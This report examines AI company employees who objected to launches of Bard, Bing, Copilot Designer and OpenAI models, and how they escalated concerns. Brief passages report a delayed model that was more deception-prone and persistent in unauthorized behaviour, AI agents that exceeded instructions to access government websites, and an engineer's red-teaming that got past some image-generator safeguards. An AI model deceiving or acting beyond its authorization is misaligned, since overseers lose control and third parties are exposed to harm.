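# AI employees who took objections to a product launch to regulators or the press

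## Who decides that an AI product ships, and what counts as going outside?

Sometimes an employee of an AI company tells the people in charge that a product should not ship, and the company ships it anyway. Most of these disputes probably stay inside the company, but in a small number of cases since 2022, staff have taken the objection to a regulator, a legislator or a reporter. In one case, a Microsoft engineer wrote letters about the image generator Copilot Designer. Others involve chatbots from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

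The employee disputes a launch decision, which here means a decision to make an AI product or model available to users, widen its availability, or keep it on the market. The definition includes keeping a product on the market because an employee may find the fault after release, when the company could still restrict or withdraw it.

### Who can object and who can veto

An AI product launch works much as it does at any company that sells something risky. A product team builds the product and wants a launch date. The company then conducts a release review, which consists of checks such as safety tests or a risk evaluation. Then an executive decides whether to launch, and a board of directors oversees the executive. Outsiders rarely learn more than that about everyday products, but several developers have published safety policies for the most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI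 Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists parts that these policies share, including when tests must happen, what would halt development, and who checks that the company follows its own policy. The details differ a good deal between policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company approves a release. Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release goes through a standard set of tests. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, or in speeding up AI research. If it has, another report describes the safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient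 and propose better ones.

The matter then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, who decides whether to go ahead and may accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

At OpenAI, only the chief executive (or a delegate) and, above them, the board can veto a launch. The Safety Advisory Group cannot. OpenAI says that leadership can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and this makes the reviewers somewhat dependent on the person they advise. Ordinary engineers have even less say. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, and may report a suspected breach of the framework.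 OpenAI undertakes to track and investigate such reports, but it does not commit to delaying the launch while it does so.

Many reasonable objections fall outside this process. The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An engineer might find that an image generator produces sexualised pictures, or that a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it, but these harms are far below that threshold. OpenAI says its other safety work deals with many lesser harms, but the framework doesn't specify who decides about those.

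An employee may object that the company broke its rules, or that it followed them and still made a bad decision. A compliance investigation can deal with a broken rule, such as a skipped test. It can do much less for an employee who agrees that every test was run but thinks the remaining risk is too high, and who was overruled by an executive whose job includes accepting risk. Even if that employee is right about the danger, there may be no breach to report.

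The rules are changing. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to show how its practices line up with legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains that the two overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently, and that the older one covers some practices the law doesn't require. An employee who says "we broke our own safety policy" may therefore be describing a legal problem or only a broken promise, and the difference will matter to a regulator. By August OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

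People without a veto sometimes still get a launch delayed. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns its own researchers had raised. Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

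It is hard to tell how much the researchers' objection influenced the decision, because OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Jackson approves of the outcome but objects to the procedure, arguing that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

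Some staff also have leverage that no policy document gives them. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, describes elite researchers who publicly criticise their employers' decisions and push executives towards stronger safety measures. Competition for talent had raised some of their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that has paid that much for someone will be reluctant to ignore their objections, but someone who tests image filters on a short contract doesn't have that leverage.

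### Inside the company, and outside it

An internal channel is any route inside a company for raising a concern, such as a manager, a safety office, a hotline, an internal forum or the board of directors. A letter to the board is still internal, even if it bypasses the chief executive. Going outside means taking the concern to someone beyond the company.

The line between ordinary work and going outside is not always clear, because AI companies bring in outside evaluators to test their models, and staff talk to them as part of the job. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in a dispute that was partly about such contacts. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they never dealt with external parties beyond the mandates of their jobs. Whether a conversation counts as going outside can depend on rules the company is still writing.

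Where the concern is plainly headed out of the company, the choice of recipient makes a large difference.

- A regulator such as the FTC, the US Federal Trade Commission, can demand documents and take a company to court if the complaint describes something that its law covers. The employee may wait a long time without hearing anything, and depends on the law to forbid retaliation, which means punishment for raising a concern.
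- A legislator can write to the company, hold a hearing and propose a bill, though one member of a legislature cannot order a product off the market. An employee who testifies does so under their own name.
- A reporter can publish within days and can keep the source's identity secret. If the company works out who it was, the employee may lose the job for breaching confidentiality, often with weaker legal protection than a report to a regulator would carry.
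- A public post needs nobody's agreement and may reach more people than any of these. The author gives up anonymity and has no investigator or editor to test the claim before the company attacks it.

These routes can lead to one another, since a legislator can read a newspaper and a regulator can open an inquiry after a hearing. Governments can also weigh in on a launch decision without any known complaint from staff. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns.

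### Objecting to a launch and warning about AI

A launch-specific complaint is an objection to one named product or model. Much of the public dissent from AI staff in 2026 was not about a particular launch. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, with a thread on X. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research (the first and largest stage of building a language model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. In October, Coxon repeated the warning to the New York City Council, according to *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (Jamaica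 Observer, 2026). In the thread, Coxon did not object to a particular product or describe a complaint made inside either company.

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also makes a general request. Its 1,171 signers, all employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signers from OpenAI. The petition had some support from senior management, as Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it expected that the world might one day need to pace AI progress.

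Coxon and the signers may be right, but their case bears on a different question from a complaint about a specific launch. In a launch complaint, the product exists, so somebody can try to reproduce the fault and check whether the release review covered it, and the company can repair the product, delay it or pull it. Coxon objects to the race itself, which no single launch decision could settle. A company could fix every fault its testers report without answering that objection. It could also sign an international agreement to slow down and still sell a chatbot that its own staff think unfit for children.

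A complaint to an official with enforcement powers counts as going outside, even when it isn't about a product launch. Former OpenAI employees, for example, signed an open letter to California's attorney general about the company's plan to become a for-profit business, as Goldman reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*.

### How far to trust the accounts

Most of what the public knows about launch disputes comes through the press, and much of that comes from people who won't give their names, often for good reason. But a reader can't tell whether an unnamed source sat in the release review or heard about it secondhand, and two unnamed sources may have heard it from the same colleague. Internal documents are better evidence, but often only the reporter has seen them, and the published story quotes a few lines. The rest of a memo might explain why the company overruled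 the objection.

Companies may be unable to answer in detail because of employee privacy, a lawsuit or an unfixed security problem, or they may prefer not to. The two look the same from outside, so a missing comment on the day of publication is weak evidence of anything.

A company's response does not always settle a dispute. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both could be describing the same reorganisation, but outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate without organisation charts from before and after.

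A leak, meaning information given to a reporter without the company's permission, is hard to classify because the source usually stays unnamed. The source may be a worried employee, but contractors, investors, business partners and executives also have access to secrets and their own reasons for sharing them. When the news site The Information published an article about supposed new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor, suspicion fell on the three dismissed employees. Korbak and colleagues deny that they were the source, and say that they don't know who was and that the article damaged their work. Calling this leak whistleblowing would mean guessing both who the source was and why they shared the information.

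Reports disagree even on basic facts. Newsday reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, while Jackson reports that it scrapped the planned October release. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls Coxon a former safety researcher, but Coxon's own post describes pretraining research.

The cases that reach the public are also a skewed sample. When a manager accepts an objection, the problem is fixed quietly and the press doesn't cover it. The GPT-6.1 Astra case became public only because the delay was news. A collection of public disputes will therefore make internal channels look worse than they are on average, though it can still show how those channels fail.

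Four questions apply to each case. The first is what the employee tried inside the company, and who heard it. A complaint that stalled with a line manager is a different failure from one that the chief executive read and rejected. The second is what the company replied, and whether the reply addressed the complaint. A general statement about commitment to safety doesn't answer a claim that somebody skipped a test. The third is what changed afterwards, and whether there is evidence that the complaint caused it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry slowdown four days after Coxon resigned, but the timing doesn't establish that the resignation prompted the call. The fourth is what happened to the employee. Dismissal is the obvious thing to look for, but resigning can also cost an employee money. Coxon quit two months before any Anthropic equity would have vested,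 according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

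## What did staff say about the hurried launches of Bard and the new Bing?

Google and Microsoft each released a chatbot in early 2023, about six weeks apart, after some of the staff who assessed AI risks objected. The rush began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had announced a similar chatbot, Meena, in 2020 and held it back as too risky, but in December 2022 its leaders declared a competitive "code red". Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, was preparing to put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing.

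Most of the public record on Google comes from two news reports published in April 2023. Bloomberg drew on accounts from 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. Insurance Journal reprinted its article as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The New York Times drew on accounts from 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft, and also on internal documents. Communications Today carries the full article as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. The two reports may not be fully independent, because some people may have talked to both outlets.

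### The objections to Bard

Shortly before Bard's public launch, Google asked employees to try it. In screenshots of the internal discussion, one worker called it "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". An employee who asked how to land a plane wrote that Bard regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. Another said it gave answers about scuba diving that "would likely result in serious injury or death".

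These messages don't show how often Bard was wrong, because Bloomberg doesn't give the number of testers or the share of good answers. The diving example is more worrying than the one about landing a plane, because a holidaymaker could easily ask a chatbot about diving, but few people would consult one while landing a plane.

In February, a Google employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Bloomberg's report does not mention a reply from anyone with authority over the launch.

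The formal objection went through the Responsible Innovation group, which was in charge of upholding Google's AI principles. Its director, Jen Gennai, had suggested at a meeting she called in December that faster releases might require some compromises. Google scored its products' readiness in several categories. Gennai said child safety still had to reach 100%, but for "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. The group had also documented concerns about chatbots in general, including false information, harm to users who become emotionally attached, and mass harassment online.

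In March, two reviewers from the group submitted their risk evaluation of Bard. They thought it wasn't ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking the release, according to two people familiar with the process. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

### What happened to the risk evaluation

Bloomberg and the Times describe Gennai's part differently. Bloomberg reported that she overruled the evaluation. The Times' sources say she edited the document, removing the recommendation and playing down the severity of the risks. The difference matters because a manager who overrules a recommendation can still leave it on file for others to read, but if she removes it, the people deciding on the launch may never see it.

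Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't solely hers. She said she had added more risks to the reviewers' list and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with continued training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. She also said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added risks to the document.

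Gennai disputes that she made Bard look safer than the reviewers thought it was. She does not deny, in either published reply, that she removed the recommendation, and what she told the Times reads like a reason for doing so. It is unclear whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers wanted to block the launch. The edit may have made little difference if somebody told them, but otherwise they approved Bard based on an evaluation that was missing its main conclusion. An outsider would need both versions of the document and a record of the meeting to settle this.

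A similar allegation appeared after Google renamed Bard as Gemini. In *Former Google employee*, a Fox report syndicated in the Mammoth Times, an unnamed former senior employee recalls that reviewers called the model unsafe and that Gennai edited their responses. This account probably adds little, since the person could be one of the New York Times' original sources.

### Google's case for launching

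Google's spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that worked on it, which doesn't address the evaluation. The company was more specific with the Times, saying it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates. By this account, the objectors lost the argument over whether to launch but influenced how Google did it. Bloomberg's sources gave a less flattering reason for the label, which could also be true. They said leaders had decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

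Some staff agreed with the launch. They told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks on its new generative AI products and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Some in the company wanted new technology to reach the public as soon as possible, so that feedback would improve it faster. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" from the code red.

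None of this contradicts the testers, because Bard could give dangerous diving advice and still be safer than a rival that millions of people were already using. The two reviewers judged whether Bard was ready, while its defenders compared it with the alternatives. That comparison is a reasonable argument for launching, since people would still have had ChatGPT if Google had held Bard back. But the argument depends on Bard being safer, and neither news report cites a test that compared the two. People might also have trusted Bard's answers more than a start-up's because of Google's reputation for reliable search.

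The "experimental" label is harder to defend as a reason for limiting the review. By Gennai's account, reviewers could list the risks of an experiment but had no say in whether it went ahead. Yet the public could use Bard from March 21, and a wrong answer about diving is just as dangerous whatever the product is called. A similar question arose in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" and published its safety documentation late. The AI governance expert Kevin Bankston told Fortune that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have a policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users.

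Google's ethics reviewers had little power over product teams. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions included Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and research on sensitive topics such as biometrics or children. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, a former employee says reviewers could ask a product team to run tests, but the team could refuse. Bloomberg's sources said safety staff were told not to get in the way of the new generative AI tools or try to kill them.

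After ChatGPT's release, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told senior executives on the company's Advanced Technology Review Council that the chief executive was pushing hard to release Google's AI. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Gennai summed up Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." According to Gennai, some executives said they would maintain safety standards. She had attended the meeting, so she knew how much the company wanted to launch when she received the reviewers' recommendation to block Bard.

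Ethics employees told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile. Several staff also objected to new community guidelines for mailing lists and internal forums. Google presented the guidelines as a way to reduce toxicity, but these staff saw them as a way to police speech. Such frustration may be one reason so many people talked to reporters. Neither outlet identifies the two reviewers, says that they were among its sources, or reports that Google punished them. The articles appeared weeks after Bard's public release.

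### Microsoft's test in India

About ten months before the Bard evaluation, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking. Some thought a chatbot was particularly ill-suited to a search engine because it sometimes gave false details. Five current and former employees told the Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow its own responsible AI guidelines.

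Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing, and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate. Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023 and in mid-March laid off the remaining members of an ethics team, who had been meeting daily with the Bing developers. Crampton said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

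OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of basing a Bing chatbot on an unreleased version of its GPT-4 model, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which summarises a June 2023 Wall Street Journal story.

A more specific allegation emerged a year later about the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that Microsoft and OpenAI ran jointly and that was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. In a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said that the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model above a threshold would be reviewed before its first release or downstream deployment. Microsoft said the companies had set up the process in 2021 and had used it for GPT-4.

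Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told the New York Times that June that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. He was repeating what someone had told him. According to the article in the NZ Herald, Microsoft quietly began the tests in India in 2022, and some OpenAI employees believed that the new version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Kokotajlo added that the board learned of the tests through reports of Bing acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

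Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He also said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. Microsoft had dated the joint board's processes to 2021, so the mention of a predecessor is a little odd, but the processes may be older than the board.

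The denial hurt Kokotajlo's credibility. He was speaking as an organiser of an open letter about whistleblower protection at AI companies, and the India test was the group's most concrete example. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a commentary from the same month, called the test Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" in the article and noted Microsoft's denial.

On August 8, 2024, two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Microsoft had first denied the secret testing and then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee's report and scrutiny from the press. Their letter refers to "Microsoft's admission" that an early version of GPT-4 was in use in India before it had safety approval.

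Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she told the court that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent, since OpenAI would need safety processes that people reliably followed as its models became more powerful.

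Kokotajlo's claim that the panel did nothing once it found out is much less certain. It is compatible with Shaw's statement that the 2023 release had approval. The panel may have looked at GPT-4 late, been satisfied, and let the launch go ahead.

Users in India had noticed problems before the main launch. Mollman (2023) reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that one of them complained about a chatbot called Sydney on Microsoft's own forum on November 23, 2022. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Shortly after the February launch, Bing's chatbot used the same name in a disturbing conversation with the Times columnist Kevin Roose. Microsoft told Semafor that month that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". That may have been accurate about when the tests began, but Microsoft didn't indicate that they had included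 a version of GPT-4. It isn't clear which model the user who complained in November had been talking to.

OpenAI's directors heard about the India test from an employee rather than from Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey. The employee took one of the directors, Tasha McCauley, aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about it. Around the same time, Altman told the directors that the joint panel had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but another director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. TechCrunch lists the India deployment among the red flags that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023. The employee's question reached people with power and seems to have affected how they saw their chief executive, but there is no sign that it changed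 anything about Bing.

Kokotajlo made a more general appeal inside OpenAI, telling Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". He said Altman seemed to agree but little changed. When he resigned, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticizing the company. His refusal put at risk vested equity he valued at about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it had never taken back vested equity and would not do so.

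### Comparing the two reviews

An overruled objection doesn't by itself show that an internal channel has failed. If Google's leaders had to accept every recommendation to block a product, the reviewers would be making the launch decisions. Reviewers can also misjudge a risk or give too little weight to a product's benefits. A more useful test is whether the decision-makers received the objection as the reviewers wrote it and dealt with it.

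Google did at least part of this. Senior leaders considered an analysis of Bard's risks and attached conditions to the launch. But if the Times' sources are right, they did not get the reviewers' conclusion in writing. Gennai's division of labour, in which reviewers describe the risks and executives decide, is sensible in principle. But executives can't tell from a list of risks how worried the reviewers are, or that two of them thought the product should not go out. Gennai could have passed on their recommendation with a note explaining why she disagreed, and the executives would still have been free to launch.

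Microsoft's failure in India was more basic, even if Campbell is right that the model was not very dangerous. The Deployment Safety Board could not weigh the risks of a test that nobody had brought to it, and OpenAI staff who might have objected could not use an internal channel to oppose a launch they didn't know about. Because the board covered both companies, OpenAI also depended on Microsoft to submit its plans. If the board did let the matter drop when it found out, product teams had little reason to think they needed its approval next time.

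The India complaint was much easier for outsiders to use than the Google reviewers' complaint, because records could show whether the panel had approved the test. Microsoft could check its records and correct its denial, and Warren and Trahan could then put precise questions to OpenAI. They asked for every instance in which a product had bypassed safety protocols, and for a flowchart of who could veto a release. The Google reviewers' complaint that Bard "wasn't ready" was a judgment that nobody outside could establish from a record, and Google's leaders could answer, as they did, that they had considered the risks and decided to accept them.

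## Why did a Microsoft engineer write to the FTC about Copilot Designer?

Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, wrote to the FTC on March 6, 2024, after spending three months urging the company to withdraw Copilot Designer or, failing that, to add warnings and raise the app's age rating. By his account, Microsoft had done none of this. Jones reported that the image generator sometimes added a sexualised woman when a user had typed only "car accident", a claim that anyone with an internet connection could check. He hoped the FTC would tell parents and teachers about the risks so they could decide whether children should use the tool.

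Jones's side of the case is almost fully documented. He wrote to the FTC and to a committee of Microsoft's board on the same day. The letter to the board committee, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), has copies of his other letters and of a post on an internal forum attached. Microsoft's side is documented only in a few short statements to reporters. It is therefore easy to establish what Jones asked for and when, but much harder to establish what people at Microsoft told him.

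### The first reports and the deleted letter

Microsoft had released the tool as Bing Image Creator in March 2023, about a year before Jones wrote to the FTC. The version he complained about ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3 model, released in October 2023. Jones did not help build the tool. His job involved AI products for Microsoft's retail customers, according to O'Brien's *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*, an Associated Press story. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator after employee goes to FTC* (2024) adds that he red-teamed the image generator in his spare time, deliberately trying to make it misbehave to find its faults.

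Jones began his tests in November 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Around December 1 he found what he called a security vulnerability in DALL·E 3, which let him get past some of the safeguards against harmful images. He told his managers, who sent him to Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The security staff closed the case the same day. In a reply that Jones gave to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, they wrote that they monitored Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts for threats, and that his report didn't seem to affect either. They suggested that he try OpenAI's website. Jones submitted the details there on December 9 and heard nothing back.

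On December 14 he published an open letter to OpenAI's directors on LinkedIn. He asked them to suspend DALL·E 3 immediately, in OpenAI's own products and for the other companies that used it. He also wanted OpenAI to review the model's whole development, starting with the removal of harmful content from the training data. He thought the company would probably have to retrain the model before releasing it again. He argued that filters added afterwards were not enough, especially if nobody had tested them rigorously.

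Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board, so Jones told his managers about the letter. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted him to delete it immediately and would explain why by email. Jones deleted it. He says he asked for the explanation repeatedly over the next month and never got one.

Microsoft may have had a legitimate security reason. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a fault before they publicise it, and Jones had waited five days after contacting OpenAI. But his letter announced the vulnerability without explaining how it worked, so an attacker would have learned little from it. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in avoiding bad publicity for a model that its products used. A lawyer could have explained the reason to Jones briefly, but he wasn't given one, and the company's published statements don't include one.

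### The January letter and the companies' denials

In late January, fake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group and reported that its members used Microsoft Designer, among other tools. On January 30, Jones wrote to Washington state's two senators, Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, to Representative Adam Smith, and to the state's attorney general, Bob Ferguson. He called the Swift images an example of the abuse he had worried about. That doesn't mean anyone had used the vulnerability he found, and GeekWire noted that the images' origin was unclear.

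He asked the four officials to look into the risks of AI image generators and how the companies that build and market them govern themselves. He also thought the government should set up a system for reporting and tracking AI risks, where employees could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Much of the letter was about the deleted LinkedIn post, which he described as part of an effort to silence him.

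Both companies denied that the vulnerability was real. Microsoft told GeekWire it had confirmed that Jones's techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image generators. OpenAI said it had investigated his report as soon as it arrived and had reached the same conclusion about its own systems. Jones had written in the LinkedIn letter that the fault was still there that morning. He didn't describe the method in any of his letters, and no outsider has published a test of it, so the dispute remains unresolved.

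Jones and the two companies, Microsoft and OpenAI, may have meant different things by a bypass. Jones claimed to have got past "some of" the safeguards and produced disturbing, violent images. If the filters checked those images and let them through, a company could say that nothing had bypassed its filters, but that would hardly reassure a parent whose child saw them. This is only a guess, because neither company published what it had tested.

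Microsoft also said it had recommended that Jones use its internal channels before going public. Jones replied that he had used them, and produced the message closing his case. Microsoft then added that it had encouraged him to report through OpenAI's channels because his report concerned an OpenAI product, and that one of its senior product leaders had passed his feedback to OpenAI. The addition supports Jones's account that Microsoft redirected him. If the addition is accurate, Microsoft had also done more with his report than it had told him.

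### The February post and OpenAI's earlier disclosure

In February, Jones met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cantwell chaired, and gave them documents. On February 14 he tried again inside the company, writing a long post on a forum for communicating with senior leaders. He asked Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer temporarily while it fixed the product. By his count the post received more than 70,000 views, about ten times as many as the Google employee's internal plea not to launch Bard.

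In December, Jones had wanted OpenAI to withdraw DALL·E 3 everywhere because he had found a way around its safeguards. Now he wanted Microsoft to withdraw one product, Copilot Designer, mostly because of what it produced for people who weren't trying to get around anything. The prompt "car accident" had given him images of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car and of several women in lingerie sitting on a car or walking past one. The prompt "pro choice" routinely produced images he considered insensitive or alarming. The companies had denied in January that his technique bypassed their safeguards, but even if they were right, the filters had allowed sexualized images he hadn't requested.

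One of Jones's other examples is weaker because the tool drew what he had requested, teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles. Many parents would still want it to refuse that request. Jones also acknowledged in the post that Copilot Designer was fairly good at catching widespread gun violence and blood.

Jones quoted a passage from OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) to show that the sexualised images were a known problem. The card is the developer's published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. In the passage Jones quoted, OpenAI acknowledged that some innocent prompts could occasionally produce suggestive images, particularly of women, and gave as one example a prompt about a person enjoying a picnic. Jones included the quotation in the forum post and in both of his March letters.

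The passage describes an early version of the model, which OpenAI had given to a small number of users before the launch. OpenAI then described a fix. When a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) detected a suggestive picture, the system generated the picture again and steered it away from whatever had triggered the classifier. When OpenAI tested the launch version with prompts chosen to provoke such pictures, they appeared in 0.7% of cases. Jones left this out. An official who read only his letter could easily think that OpenAI had released the model without trying to solve the problem.

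The omission is a flaw in the letters, but it doesn't refute Jones. OpenAI had measured its own system, and Microsoft used different safeguards with the same model. Even OpenAI's two services offering DALL·E 3, ChatGPT and the one for software developers, differed in some safeguards and could give different results. The 0.7% figure is therefore weak evidence about Copilot Designer, which Jones had tested himself.

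Jones made a similar point to O'Brien. He thought the core issue lay with OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems he had found in Copilot Designer. If so, Microsoft could have fixed much of this without waiting for OpenAI, and sending Jones to OpenAI's website was a poor response. But this argument also weakens his December letter, because if better safeguards around the model solved most of the problem, OpenAI had less reason to withdraw DALL·E 3 from everyone.

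His December proposal to clean up the training data might have reduced the sexualised images, but it might also have brought back a bias against depicting women, a risk he didn't discuss. OpenAI's broad filters for sexual and violent content had caused that bias by removing a disproportionate number of pictures of women. OpenAI had deliberately loosened those filters and added narrower ones for the worst categories, while still removing the most explicit images before training.

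### What Jones asked of the FTC and the board

In his letter of March 6, Jones asked the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, to help educate the public, especially parents and teachers who might recommend Copilot Designer for school projects, about the product's risks. He also hoped the agency would work with companies to make AI safer and to display the risks more prominently in consumer products. He did not ask the FTC to stop Copilot Designer, or even to investigate Microsoft, so the Tom's Hardware headline *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* overstates his request.

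These were modest requests, since an agency can publish advice for parents without proving that anyone broke the law. But the letter also contained grounds for a more serious charge of misleading marketing, which the FTC can act against. Jones wrote that Microsoft was marketing the tool as safe for everyone, including children of any age, while it knew of "systemic issues". He cited the Android app's rating, "E for Everyone", and the slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." The rating is the better evidence, because the slogan came from a Super Bowl advertisement for Copilot, Microsoft's wider family of AI assistants, and could just mean that the product was easy to get.

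He told the FTC that he had asked Microsoft to withdraw the product and, when it refused, had suggested adding warnings and changing the app's rating to "Mature 17+". He also listed other kinds of harmful content, including political bias, underage drinking, conspiracy theories and religion. The list adds little because he gave the FTC no example for any item on it, and it is hard to see how an official could act on "religion". The car accident prompt is much more useful, because telling a child not to ask for violent or sexual pictures doesn't help if the tool supplies them unasked.

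The letter to Microsoft's board went to its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Jones had emailed the committee an archive of more than 200 worrying images, and he asked it for two independent investigations and a review:

- an investigation into whether the legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete the LinkedIn letter;
- an investigation into management's decisions to keep marketing AI products with significant safety risks without telling consumers, including children, about them;
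- an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents and trained its staff to respond to them.

The interference charge is the weakest of these. Jones said he didn't know whether Microsoft had passed his letter on to OpenAI's directors. GeekWire had also published it by the end of January, so they could have read it there. He had better grounds for complaining that Microsoft had ordered him to delete a personal letter about safety and then refused to tell him why.

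Jones held up Google as a better example. In February, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate people after users mocked its historically inaccurate pictures, such as people of colour as German soldiers in 1943. Jones praised the company for acting immediately. But Google acted after a public backlash, as Duffy's CNN story *Microsoft employee* makes clear, so the comparison doesn't show that it listened to its staff any better than Microsoft did.

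### An inbox without tracking numbers

As an insider, Jones could describe how Microsoft handled complaints about the image generator, which outsiders could not learn by testing it. He told the board that Microsoft's processes for reporting AI problems were "confusing, inconsistent, and immature". Staff could email the Office of Responsible AI at an address that reached five employees. Senders got no tracking number or promised response time, and it didn't seem to Jones that anyone monitored the address around the clock. He knew of no system that tracked these reports from submission to resolution. When he met a senior leader responsible for Copilot Designer, he learned that the office did not forward reports about the product to the people who ran it.

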